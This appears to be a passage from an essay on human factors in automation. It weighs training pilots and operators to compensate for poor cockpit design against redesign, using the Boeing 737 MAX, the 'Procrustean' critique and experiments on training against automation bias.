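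Managers also described two ways of saving time. Some taught only a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest while carrying passengers. Woods and Sarter note the irony that these courses covered the easiest parts and left out the hardest. Others taught "recipes", fixed sequences of steps for common tasks. Recipes are quick to teach and keep beginners from being overwhelmed, but managers admitted relying on them more than anyone liked. A pilot who knows only a recipe may not know what to do when the aircraft does something unexpected halfway through it.

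Woods and Sarter don't say how many managers made each remark, so their paper shows that airlines used training this way but not how common this was. Some of the remarks also reflect tight budgets more than bad design. Airlines were under pressure to cut training time, and when a course improved, they tended to teach the same material faster instead of teaching more. Even a well-designed cockpit could have been difficult to teach in the time they allowed.

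Training that makes up for poor design can also hide it. Woods and Sarter argue that poor automation design causes few accidents because pilots and airlines adapt to it. If so, a good safety record doesn't prove that a cockpit is well designed, and better training reduces the pressure on manufacturers to improve the design. Trainers in Woods and Sarter's study wanted designers to make systems easier to learn, while designers wanted airlines to provide better training. Wiener, who thought the designer must be the first line of defence against error, complained that the industry treated training departments as "a dumping ground for inadequate design of hardware or software".

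### Paying once or paying every day

*So what's it doing now?*, a 2012 article by Isaac and Lord for pilots and air traffic controllers, makes the economic case against compensatory training. It includes an unattributed remark that considering human factors properly during design is costly, "but the cost is paid only once". If operators have to compensate for a bad design through training, the cost recurs every day, and nobody can be sure they will respond correctly when it matters.

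EGHD (2022), a European expert group on the human side of air traffic management, cites an estimate by EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, that a problem costing €1 to correct at the design stage may cost up to €60 during development and up to €100 once the system is in service. The FAA has a similar rule of thumb, that each dollar spent early on human factors saves $100 in later fixes. These are round numbers from organisations that want more spending on human factors, so the exact ratios are less reliable than the general point that late changes cost much more.

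Suppose an awkward control means that each pilot needs an extra half hour of training a year, at a cost of $200. The control is on 500 aircraft flown by 5,000 pilots, and replacing it would cost $40,000 per aircraft.

| Option | Cost |
|---|---|
| Train every pilot for one year | $1 million |
| Train every pilot for five years | $5 million |
| Train every pilot for 30 years | $30 million |
| Replace the control on all 500 aircraft | $20 million |
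| Correct it at the design stage, at a hundredth of the cost of replacement | $200,000 |

Correcting the control before production would have cost about as much as ten weeks of training. Replacing it in aircraft already in service takes 20 years to pay for itself, and the savings shrink as the fleet ages. An airline that plans to retire its aircraft in five years would therefore save money by training its pilots.

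The manufacturer pays for a better design, while airlines pay for most of the training. Even when redesign would be cheaper overall, the manufacturer may have little reason to pay for it unless customers demand it. Woods and Sarter noted that because the whole industry benefits from a change, each part of it can argue that another part should pay.

The table also leaves out safety. It treats a trained pilot with an awkward control as equal to a pilot with a good one, an assumption that the remark about responding correctly casts doubt on. In calm conditions, training can bring people using a poor design up to the same standard as people using a good one, but Taylor and Garvey found in an experiment published in 1959 that the difference returned under stress. A proper comparison would have to include the cost of the errors that remain after training.

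### The hierarchy of hazard controls

Under the hierarchy of hazard controls, safety engineers remove a hazard by design if they can, guard against it if they can't, and rely on warnings and training only for what is left.

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out the rule for American military equipment. It lists five kinds of measure in order of decreasing effectiveness:

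1. Choose a design or material that eliminates the hazard.
2. Alter the design so that an accident is less likely or less severe.
3. Add engineered features or devices that interrupt an accident.
4. Add devices that warn people of the danger.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

For the descent knob, the manufacturer would start by giving angle and rate of descent separate controls. If that weren't feasible, it could limit how steep a descent the knob can command near the ground. Next would come an engineered feature, such as an automatic pull-up, and then a warning device, such as an alarm that sounds when the aircraft gets too close to terrain. Training pilots to check the mode would come last.

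The order reflects how much each measure depends on people. Separate controls work on every flight, even when the pilot is tired. A lesson works only if the pilot attended it, remembers it, recognises the situation and has time to act. Under the military standard, no amount of training allows an organisation to classify a hazard as eliminated. If an accident could kill someone, the standard advises against relying only on training, procedures, signs and protective equipment.

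International and European rules also put design before training. ISO 12100, the 2010 international standard on machinery safety, gives designers three steps, in order: inherently safe design, then guards and other protective measures, then information for the user. Training comes after all three and is left to the organisation that uses the machine. Article 9(5) of the European Union's AI Act applies the same approach to high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medicine and recruitment.

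| Stage | US military standard | ISO 12100 | AI Act, Article 9(5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Eliminate the hazard, or alter the design to reduce risk | Inherently safe design | Eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible |
| Protection | Engineered features, then warning devices | Guards and other protective measures | Mitigation and control measures for risks that cannot be eliminated |
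| People | Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Information for use, followed by the user's own measures, including training | Information for deployers and, where appropriate, training |

The three texts differ in how much redesign they require. The military standard calls for the lowest acceptable risk "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance", so a programme manager can reject a better design because it would take too long. Article 9(5) makes technical feasibility the limit and doesn't mention cost, but it lacks the military standard's advice against relying on training alone for the gravest hazards. A company that showed it could do no more through design could still leave a serious risk to training, if it judged the remaining risk acceptable.

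None of them forbids training or treats it as a waste of money. Olson, in a paper for the US Air Force's Air University, argues that the risks of cockpit automation require changes in design, procedures and training together. Redesign can also introduce new problems. Wiener reports that early versions of the alarm that warns pilots of approaching terrain produced many false alarms, although the alarm eventually proved highly effective. The hierarchy sets out what an engineer should try first and how much confidence to place in each measure.

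### When compensatory training is justified

The strongest case for compensatory training concerns equipment that is already in use. Harry Orlady, a retired airline captain, accepts in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Advanced Cockpit Technology In the Real World* (1991) that training should not be a remedy for poor design. But he writes that once an airline has bought an aircraft, the quality of its design becomes almost academic, because crews have to fly it safely. An airline that refused to teach the quirks of its cockpits, in the hope of forcing the manufacturer to remove them, would be putting its passengers at risk.

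Compensatory training also makes sense as a temporary measure. Engineers may need a year to design, test and certify a change, while instructors can warn every pilot within a week. But the lesson can become permanent, because it costs little each year and nobody is responsible for ending it. An airline can guard against this by recording which fault each lesson compensates for, who must fix it and by when. If the deadline passes, the airline at least knows it is relying on the lesson indefinitely.

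Training for hazards that no designer can remove doesn't compensate for poor design. Pilots, for example, have to know how to escape windshear, a sudden change in wind that can push an aircraft towards the ground. In the early programmes Wiener describes, one procedure had pilots raise the nose until the stall warning began, then fly at the edge of that warning. Newer aircraft displayed a yellow line showing how far to raise the nose, and this better design simplified the training by removing one difficult part.

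These arguments justify teaching operators about a design fault today, but not repeating it in the next model, where the manufacturer can still correct it cheaply.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a harder case because Boeing avoided both training and safer design. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

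The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to make the MAX handle more like its predecessors. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring the angle to the airflow. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down needlessly, and do so again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it.

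For commercial reasons, Boeing wanted pilots of earlier 737s to be able to fly the MAX after a short computer-based course, without simulator training. The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, published in September 2020, found that Boeing had agreed to charge Southwest Airlines $1 million less per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. The report also quotes notes from a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system.

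Keeping training short is a reasonable aim. The National Academies chapter by Shields and colleagues recommends it, and a cockpit that pilots can learn quickly is usually a good one. But a manufacturer can shorten a course either by making the aircraft simpler or by leaving material out, as Boeing did when it omitted MCAS from the pilots' manual. A customer who sees only the length of the course can't tell which the manufacturer has done.

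In January 2021, Boeing admitted in an agreement with the US Department of Justice that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed. Boeing had designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to low speeds, and the two pilots concealed this change. Boeing was charged over the deception but not over the design of MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion: a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, $1.77 billion for its airline customers, and $500 million for the families of those who died.

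Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to intervene if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it shouldn't. Pilots already had a procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which ended with switching off the electric motor that drives it. According to the House committee, Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, in line with federal guidance. The committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator, and had judged the result "catastrophic".

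The US National Transportation Safety Board examined this assumption in a September 2019 report. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but without the other effects of a failed sensor. In both accidents, the failed sensor also set off a continuous stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to diagnose the problem amid these warnings, soon after take-off. The Lion Air captain brought the nose back up more than 20 times without recognising the problem as a runaway stabiliser.

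Boeing relied on pilots to respond to a hazard that could destroy the aircraft, when it could have used an engineered safeguard, which is higher in the hierarchy. It also expected this response from pilots who did not know that MCAS existed.

After the Lion Air crash, the quickest remedy available was to remind crews of the runaway stabiliser procedure. Boeing issued a bulletin doing so on 6 November 2018, and the FAA made it mandatory the next day. In December, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause as many as 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if left uncorrected. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

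The Ethiopian crash followed three months later. The crew switched off the motor, as the bulletin instructed, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser enough with the hand wheel. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS was a cause, but objected that Ethiopia's final report neglected the crew's performance, including their failure to control the aircraft's speed. Better-trained pilots might have saved the aircraft, but the bulletin left the crew to carry out, in a few busy minutes, a procedure that would have been unnecessary if MCAS had compared two sensors.

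The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to return to service on 18 November 2020. MCAS, the plane's automatic nose-down system, now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and doesn't act if they disagree. It pushes the nose down only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. The FAA also required every MAX pilot to train in a full flight simulator, a requirement Boeing had spent years trying to avoid.

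The test separates the training that the redesign made unnecessary from the training pilots still need. Pilots no longer have to recognise that MCAS is repeatedly acting on one bad sensor, because the software now also uses the second sensor, which the aircraft always had. A stabiliser motor can still run away for other reasons, so pilots practise stopping it and turning the trim wheel by hand at low and high speeds, a skill they would need in any 737.

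When European regulators cleared the MAX to fly again in January 2021, crews still had to learn at least one procedure that made up for poor design. A failed sensor could still set off a false stall warning that shook the control column for the rest of the flight, and the regulators allowed pilots to stop the shaking by pulling a circuit breaker. In December 2022, the US Congress passed a law requiring a proper means of shutting off false stall warnings on the MAX. Existing aircraft must have it within three years after the FAA certifies the largest version, the MAX 10.

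## The Procrustean bed: fitting people to machines

When pilots learn to pull a circuit breaker to silence a false stall warning, they adapt to a fault that remains in the aircraft. Critics call this a Procrustean approach, which means improving a human-machine system by changing the person (through training, procedures or selection) instead of the machine. The term comes from Procrustes, a bandit in Greek myth who invited travellers to sleep in his iron bed, then stretched those who were too short for it and cut the legs of those who were too long.

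Training people to suit a machine doesn't always compensate for poor design. Pilots have to learn to land an aeroplane, for example, and no feasible cockpit would make those lessons unnecessary. Critics of fitting people to machines therefore have to explain why it is a poor way to improve a system even when the machine has no obvious fault.

### How the idea developed

Before the Second World War, researchers who wanted better results from people and machines mostly studied the people. De Winter and Hancock trace research on training to the 1900s, on procedures to the 1910s and on selection to the 1920s. Its best-known figure was Frederick Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management". In 1911, he advised employers to find the most efficient way to do each task, select suitable workers, train them to do exactly what the task required, and use pay to make them comply.

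The war exposed the limits of this approach. Anti-aircraft gunners couldn't track fast aircraft, and pilots made serious errors in cluttered cockpits. Researchers began to study how to fit machines to people, and their field became known as human factors. De Winter and Hancock quote a 1960 article by F. V. Taylor (not the Taylor of scientific management), who wrote that "machinery had finally outrun the man's ability to adapt".

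A year earlier, he and W. D. Garvey had put the word "Procrustean" in the title of a paper on the limits of training. Hollnagel (2021), in *Safer Systems*, quotes their starting point that an engineer can alter the man to fit the machine or modify the machine to fit the man. They asked whether training could remove the difference in performance between a good system and a worse one.

The criticism returned in 1983 in *Cognitive systems engineering* (reprinted as Hollnagel and Woods, 1999), the paper that founded the field of that name. Hollnagel and Woods write that traditional studies of people and machines worked mainly at the physical and physiological level. Their own approach treats the operator and the machine as one system that plans and adapts. On this view, perfecting the operator alone may achieve little, because the operator's performance depends on what the machine does.

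De Winter and Hancock revived the word "Procrustean" in 2021 to argue that human factors science is necessary. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) applied it to the field itself in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, accusing the field of trying to make people behave like reliable machine parts.

### Stretching and cutting

Training stretches people when it takes them beyond what they could do naturally. Hollnagel and Dekker note that few people can fly a modern aircraft or control a nuclear power station by intuition, so operators need long, specialised courses.

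Training can also cut people down, by holding them to less than they can do. An employer might teach workers one sequence of steps and forbid any other. Hollnagel and Dekker trace this to scientific management, under which any competence beyond the needs of the job was wasted effort. The "recipes" that some airlines taught their pilots are a milder example.

The same operator can undergo both. An airline pilot spends years acquiring unusual skills and then has to follow a checklist word for word.

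Organisations often respond to an accident by fitting people to the machine. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook write that the search for causes tends to stop at the person closest to the accident who could have acted differently. Those in charge then call for that person's removal, remedial training for everyone else, and more policies and procedures. These measures all change people without requiring anyone to examine the machine.

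A machine can also restrict people without any training. Hollnagel and Dekker compare software to an automaton, a device with a fixed set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. It can only use inputs that its designer defined. If the operator enters anything else, the machine may ignore it, return to a default state, or interpret it as something the operator did not intend. The A320 crew near Strasbourg set a rate of descent when they meant to set an angle, and the autopilot accepted the rate as a valid input. To avoid such errors, operators have to limit themselves to the responses the designer expected, as callers do with an automated telephone menu.

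In selection, the other Procrustean method, the employer admits only people who already fit the machine. De Winter and Hancock point out that too few people may fit, that selection excludes people based on a statistic, and that it can't work for products such as household robots, which almost anyone should be able to use.

### Taylor and Garvey's experiment

Taylor and Garvey compared two tracking systems, in which the operator moves a control to keep a marker on a target. One system was better than the other, but with training, operators came to perform equally well on both. When the experimenters put them under stress, the original difference in performance returned.

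This result matters to anyone who buys equipment. Suppose a navy is choosing between two tracking consoles and scores operators out of 100. The numbers here are invented:

| Operators and conditions | Console A | Console B |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners, calm | 80 | 60 |
| Trained operators, calm | 95 | 94 |
| Trained operators, under stress | 85 | 65 |

If the navy tests the consoles only with trained operators in calm conditions, it will find a difference of one point. If console B is slightly cheaper, the navy will probably buy it and won't discover the 20-point difference until its operators are in trouble. A manufacturer's demonstration can be even more misleading, because the people giving it have usually had the most practice.

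The navy could find out more by also testing beginners, recording how many hours they need to reach the standard, and giving trained operators a second task or an unexpected fault. Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX had a similar weakness, because they left out the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off.

Chiles (1969) blamed researchers for part of this problem. He told a symposium in Amsterdam that they had been unable to give designers precise information about human performance, partly because their experiments didn't deal with the conditions that mattered in real systems.

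It is less clear how far the experiment supports a general conclusion about training. Hollnagel takes it to show that the effects of training break down under stress and that people go back to what is natural to them. But a difference in performance can return under stress without operators losing what they gained from training. In the invented example, trained operators of console B still do better under stress than beginners do in calm conditions.

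Effort may explain the result equally well. Operators of the worse system might have matched the others only by concentrating harder, which left them less attention to spare when conditions became difficult. If so, more practice could narrow the difference again, because a well-practised task takes less attention. More practice of the same kind would help much less if people really do revert to their natural behaviour, but the better console is the safer purchase in both cases.

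Tracking is also a continuous manual task, which is quite different from watching an autopilot for hours and then having to work out why it disconnected. The experiment doesn't show how much a better display would help a supervisor do that.

### The argument against fitting people to machines

Taylor and Garvey's case and de Winter and Hancock's fit together into one argument:

1. To improve a human-machine system, one has to change either the person or the machine.
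2. Changing the person brings only a limited gain.
3. That gain is least reliable under stress, when people need it most.
4. The demands of technology grow faster than human abilities.
5. So lasting improvement has to come from changing the machine.

A company can change both the person and the machine, and usually has to, since a new display requires at least a little training. It can also automate the task or change the conditions of work, for example by adding a second operator, so the choice between person and machine is too simple. Hollnagel prefers to "tune" the whole system, adjusting its functions so that they work well together. This is a sensible aim, but he gives little guidance on which adjustments to make, such as whether to replace a badly designed control.

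The other premises need more evidence, and de Winter and Hancock try to put numbers on two of them.

### The threefold estimate

De Winter and Hancock estimate that procedures, training and selection can each improve performance about threefold. Their main examples are old ones:

| Method | Measure | From | To | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Bricks laid per hour | 120 | 350 | 2.9 |
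| Training | Seconds to press the right keys, in Seibel's experiment | 1.2 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Selection | Chance of above-average job performance, lowest and highest tenth on a test | 24% | 77% | 3.2 |

The bricklaying figures come from Frank and Lillian Gilbreth, who studied bricklayers' movements and cut the motions per brick from 18 to five. De Winter and Hancock also cite Frederick Taylor, who tripled the productivity of coal shovellers.

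Taylor's shovelling is an odd example of fitting people to a machine. He got his result after trying shovels of various sizes and weights, so he was partly fitting the tool to the worker. According to a history of job design from the National Academies Press, followers of scientific management also redesigned jobs together with the machinery, including jigs and feeding mechanisms. Some of the gain that de Winter and Hancock attribute to procedures may therefore have come from better design.

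The selection figures come from a simulation of 10,000 people in which test scores and job performance had a correlation of 0.4, a value that de Winter and Hancock consider realistic. The ratio of 3.2 compares people with the best scores to people with the worst, but an employer without the test would not have hired only the worst. If the employer had chosen at random, about 50% of its staff would have been above average. Hiring only from the top tenth of scorers would raise that share to 77%, roughly one and a half times as many. Average performance would improve even less, from 500 to about 535 on a scale with a standard deviation of 50.

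De Winter and Hancock support the simulation with real data on about 41,000 American military trainees from the 1940s. Test scores correlated at roughly 0.45 with success in training, so selection clearly helped. But the data concern who finished the course, and some trainees left out of fear of flying or at their own request. The data don't show that the selected pilots later flew three times as well.

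The examples therefore measure different things: a rate of work, a reaction time and a probability. De Winter and Hancock mention in a note that the three methods combined might bring a 27-fold improvement if their effects multiply. That figure is hard to interpret when one of the threefold improvements is a ratio of probabilities. Well-selected people may also start closer to the limit of what training can achieve, in which case the gains would overlap.

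De Winter and Hancock acknowledge much of this uncertainty. They write that three could be too low, because some people become extraordinarily skilled after thousands of hours of deliberate practice. It could also be too high, because repetitive, standardised work made employees dissatisfied and less productive in the long term, and because training often transfers poorly to new situations.

The threefold figure is best treated as a rough one for fast, repetitive work. None of the main examples involves supervising automation, where success may mean noticing one fault in a year, so there is no obvious rate to triple.

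The argument holds whatever the number is, as long as some problems remain however good the operator becomes. The Space Shuttle had such a problem. In early test flights, a pilot's movement of the stick took about a quarter of a second to affect the pitch of the nose. A pilot who saw no response would move the stick further. When the nose then moved too far, the pilot would correct in the other direction, again too late and by too much. Extensively trained test pilots could not prevent the resulting oscillation during landing. Engineers at NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center corrected it with a filter that reduced the effect of the stick when the pilot moved it back and forth rapidly.

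### Training for stress

If training always failed under stress, nobody would board an aircraft. The more useful question is which training survives it.

Hollnagel predicts that in an emergency, people stretched by training will do too little because they fall back on their natural abilities, while people held to a simplified procedure will do too much because they abandon it. For example, a stretched pilot might stop checking the instruments, while a plant operator used to a strict procedure might start changing settings that should have stayed the same under that procedure. Taylor and Garvey's result fits the first half of this prediction but is not direct evidence for the second.

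Trainers can also prepare people for stress. McClernon, McCauley and colleagues (2011), in *Stress Training Improves Performance During a Stressful Flight*, found that this preparation helped. Unpredictable practice also helped the Delft pilots handle a new emergency. Both results suggest that gains from training do not always disappear when conditions become difficult.

However, neither experiment showed that stress training lets operators of a worse machine perform as well as operators of a better one. Operators of the better machine would probably benefit from the same training too.

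### The pace of technology

De Winter and Hancock compare the speed of human evolution with that of technology. They fitted a curve to 247 estimates of the skull capacity of humans and their ancestors. According to the curve, capacity has grown by less than one cubic centimetre in the past thousand years, from about 1,454. For technology, they use the futurist Ray Kurzweil's list of milestones, which runs from the origin of life to the personal computer. Each interval between milestones is about 60% shorter than the one before.

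They acknowledge that the two scales aren't comparable. A bigger weakness is that operators adapt to machines by learning, not by evolving larger brains. A person can learn to fly in a few years with the same brain as a medieval farmer. Kurzweil's list also depends on which events he chose to include.

More advanced technology is not always more demanding to use. The yellow line for escaping windshear, for example, made a difficult manoeuvre simpler. Technology becomes more demanding when designers add functions without making them easier to understand, as with the many autopilot modes that Woods and Sarter criticised. This supports de Winter and Hancock's conclusion that machines should suit people, but for a different reason. Designers can control how demanding a machine is, but nobody can do much about the limits of human attention.

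### The stretching that no design can remove

The simplest reply to the Procrustean charge is that people will always have to adapt to machines to some extent. Hollnagel and Dekker accept this, and even criticise Boeing for avoiding extra training on the 737 MAX, because this denied pilots the chance to develop abilities they would need.

De Winter and Hancock reach the same view from the opposite starting point, arguing that automating a task does not free anyone from "the Procrustean mandate". Unless a machine is fully automatic, they say, safety depends on how well people intervene, so drivers can and should learn to take over from an automated car.

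Engineers can shift some of the adaptation to the machine. *APECS* (2025) proposes a control system that adjusts itself to its operator, on the grounds that novices learn slowly. In the flight training data it cites, people learning a tracking task were still improving after many dozens of runs. A program adjusts the controls until a simulated, human-like operator performs better with a model of the machine. The system then modifies the real operator's inputs accordingly.

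If the machine alters an operator's stick movements, the operator still has to form a mental model of the alterations as well as of the machine. *APECS* therefore rules out some changes, such as reversing the direction of a control or turning a small movement into a large one. A system that keeps adjusting could also surprise an operator who moves to another machine or has to keep working when the adjustment fails.

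### People as the adaptable part

Hollnagel and Dekker mainly object to the belief that people should perform uniformly. They distinguish "work-as-imagined", what designers and managers have in mind, from "work-as-done", what people actually do. The two always differ because nobody can foresee all the conditions in which people will work. Operators close the gap by adjusting, so Hollnagel and Dekker regard human variability as an asset.

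One of their examples comes from a 1996 study by Cook and Woods of a new monitoring system in operating theatres. During heart surgery, the anaesthetic team had to follow rapid changes in blood pressure, and the system's standard display did not suit this. Before each operation, technicians therefore had to recreate what staff came to call the "normal" screen. They plugged in the sensors, labelled and zeroed each channel, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale, and brought up that window.

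Chiles had likewise observed in 1969 that designers succeeded partly by "adding a liberal portion of the extreme adaptability of the human operator".

Such adaptability keeps imperfect systems working, but in a hospital, as in a cockpit, it can also hide their faults. A manager who saw only the finished screen might have concluded that the monitor worked well.

Hollnagel and Dekker also argue that people are sometimes safer when they break the rules, particularly in situations the rules didn't anticipate. They cite a book about the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea. Many workers gathered in the accommodation block to await rescue, as the emergency plan required, and died there. Others survived by jumping into the sea.

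But improvisation can also go wrong, as it did when the Ethiopian Airlines crew switched the stabiliser motor back on. Hollnagel quotes the physicist Ernst Mach's remark that knowledge and error come from the same mental sources and "only success can tell one from the other". An organisation therefore can't forbid only the harmful variations, since it may not know at the time which ones they are.

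This is a good reason to leave operators some discretion in unfamiliar situations, but a weaker argument against procedures for familiar ones, where designers have had time to learn what works. Hollnagel and Dekker go further and claim that trying to constrain people through training or design increases their variability. They support this with reasoning and selected cases, but don't compare workplaces with stricter and looser rules.

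### Where the critics disagree

De Winter and Hancock agree with Hollnagel and Dekker that training can't make up for everything a machine demands, but the two pairs disagree about what should replace training.

De Winter and Hancock see human factors science as the alternative to fitting people to machines. People have stable limits that researchers can measure, so engineers can design machines to suit them. Training and selection still help, but only to a certain extent.

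Hollnagel and Dekker doubt that design can avoid the problem so easily. To fit a machine to "the human", a designer must first imagine that human, and may imagine someone who obeys every instruction but becomes creative when the instructions fail. They call this figure the "worker-as-imagined". A machine built for such a person can fit real operators as badly as one designed with no particular person in mind, and they will again have to adapt to it. Hollnagel and Dekker also object to comparing people with machines, because the comparison makes human variation look like a defect. De Winter and Hancock's threefold estimate relies on such a comparison, since it measures people mostly by speed and output, although they warn that this neglects other aspects of work, such as satisfaction.

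The two positions are closer in practice than this suggests. Hollnagel and Dekker accept changing bad controls, but want designers to find out first how people actually work. They suggest asking operators what obstacles they face and what is "the stupidest thing we're asking you to do". Researchers could then use De Winter and Hancock's measurements to check whether a new design is better, provided they also test it under stress.

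Both pairs of critics would have reason to want separate controls in place of the two-purpose descent knob. Under Hollnagel and Dekker's approach, somebody would watch how pilots avoid the mistake now, before the redesign. Some crews, for example, may read the setting aloud to each other and catch other errors that way too. If the new cockpit gives them no reason to read it aloud, the airline may have to teach the habit.

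## Whether training can stop people relying too much on automation

An airline can teach pilots to read a setting aloud, but the habit catches mistakes only if they also think about whether the setting is right. Many courses for supervisors assume that people will do this once they know about complacency and automation bias. Experiments since the 1990s suggest that training reduces some errors of over-reliance but leaves others about as common as before.

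A trainer can tell people about the bias, teach them the system's limits, or let them experience its errors in practice. One course can use all three methods, but the methods have different effects.

### Omission and commission errors

In an omission error, the automation fails to point out a problem and the person misses it too, such as when a doctor overlooks a growth because the AI didn't mark it. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong recommendation even though other available information contradicts it, such as when a doctor removes healthy tissue because the AI marked it.

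Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and the map were always right.

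The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed 3.92 of them on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for the others. A course that taught people to ignore the aid would therefore make them worse at the task. The difficulty is teaching them to catch the aid's errors while still benefiting from its help.

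These students underestimated the aid's reliability but still checked it too little. It announced 94% of events, and they estimated that it announced only about 81%. This is a problem for any course that consists mainly of telling people that automation can be wrong, because these students already believed that.

### Telling people about the bias

Skitka's next experiment compared three sets of instructions. It used the same task with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Everyone again learned that the aid could be wrong but the gauges could not.

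| What the experimenters told the students | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check what the aid tells you | 3.84 |
| You must check what the aid tells you | 3.31 |
| You must check, because people tend to over-rely on such aids, and these are the errors they make | 2.59 |

Explaining the bias cut commission errors by about a third. Ordering students to check, without the explanation, made no significant difference. Neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction or adding a second crew member to help with monitoring.

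A reduction of a third is a good result for a few minutes of explanation, although the students who received this explanation still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. No combination of briefing, prompt and partner significantly changed the number of omission errors, and students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern when they published the study.

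One likely reason is that a wrong instruction can remind people of the lesson. When the aid tells them to press a button, they recall that they are supposed to look at the gauge first. When the aid misses something, nothing reminds them, so they have to keep checking the gauges the whole time while also attending to the joystick.

The students did the task straight after the briefing, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would have survived until the following week.

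Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots used to computerised cockpits in airline-type flight scenarios. Holding the pilots accountable, as employers might do to encourage more careful checking, had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but that doesn't show that employers can make pilots feel accountable. Careful pilots may be more likely both to check and to feel accountable.

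The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing cues they had expected but that had not been there. Trainers who ask people after a course whether they now check the automation may therefore get sincere but wrong answers.

### Practising with an aid that fails

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, researchers in Berlin, tried giving people experience of failures. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 24 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, which each showed a reading for ten seconds. They also had two smaller tasks to keep up with.

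The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they practised with the aid. The experimenters warned them all that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid then worked perfectly throughout practice for half the students, but failed to announce two of the ten faults for the others. After each practice unit, the experimenters went through the results with this second group so that they knew what they had missed.

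Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| Measure | Students who had only heard a warning | Students who had experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings requested per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

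Few training experiments find a difference between groups as large as the one at the first missed fault, though each group had only about a dozen people. The difference had almost disappeared by the next missed fault, because the students who had only been warned had by then experienced a failure too. One real failure seems to have taught them about as much as the training had taught the others. The training was still valuable because it let students experience their first failure where it could do no harm.

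It had no effect on commission errors. When the aid gave its false diagnosis, 74% of the students accepted it, and the proportion was almost the same in both groups.

Bahner and colleagues had expected this because an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper had found the reverse. In that experiment, students who had practised with an aid that sometimes gave false diagnoses later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning. But they didn't monitor the system any more closely while the aid was silent.

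People apparently learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail. This is somewhat sensible, since an aid can be good at raising alarms and bad at explaining them, but trainers then have to include failures of every important function in the training. That is feasible for an aid that raises alarms and names faults, but much harder for a chatbot that answers almost any question.

### How long the effect lasts

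In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used an updated version of the same simulator to test whether the lesson wears off after a long run of correct advice. They told all 88 participants, who were engineering students, that the aid was imperfect and that they should always cross-check it. Half then received a false diagnosis at the start of their session. After that, the aid was right either five or 20 times in a row before it gave a false diagnosis at the end.

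| Correct diagnoses before the last, false one | Accepted it, with no earlier failure | Accepted it, after an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups together | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

Seeing one false diagnosis made students much less likely to accept another. Only 11 students made this error, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The difference between students who had seen a false diagnosis and those who had not was smaller after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. The effect may have been fading, but the difference changed by only two or three people, which could easily be chance.

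The students' checking is better evidence that the effect of an early failure lasted. Among students who worked for the full two hours, those who had experienced an early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. The difference held throughout, even though the first group's trust in the aid partly recovered in the hour or so after the failure.

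Two hours is short compared with the months or years that a pilot or plant operator may go without a serious failure. If the lesson fades as rarely used knowledge does, people will need to repeat it, and these experiments don't show how often.

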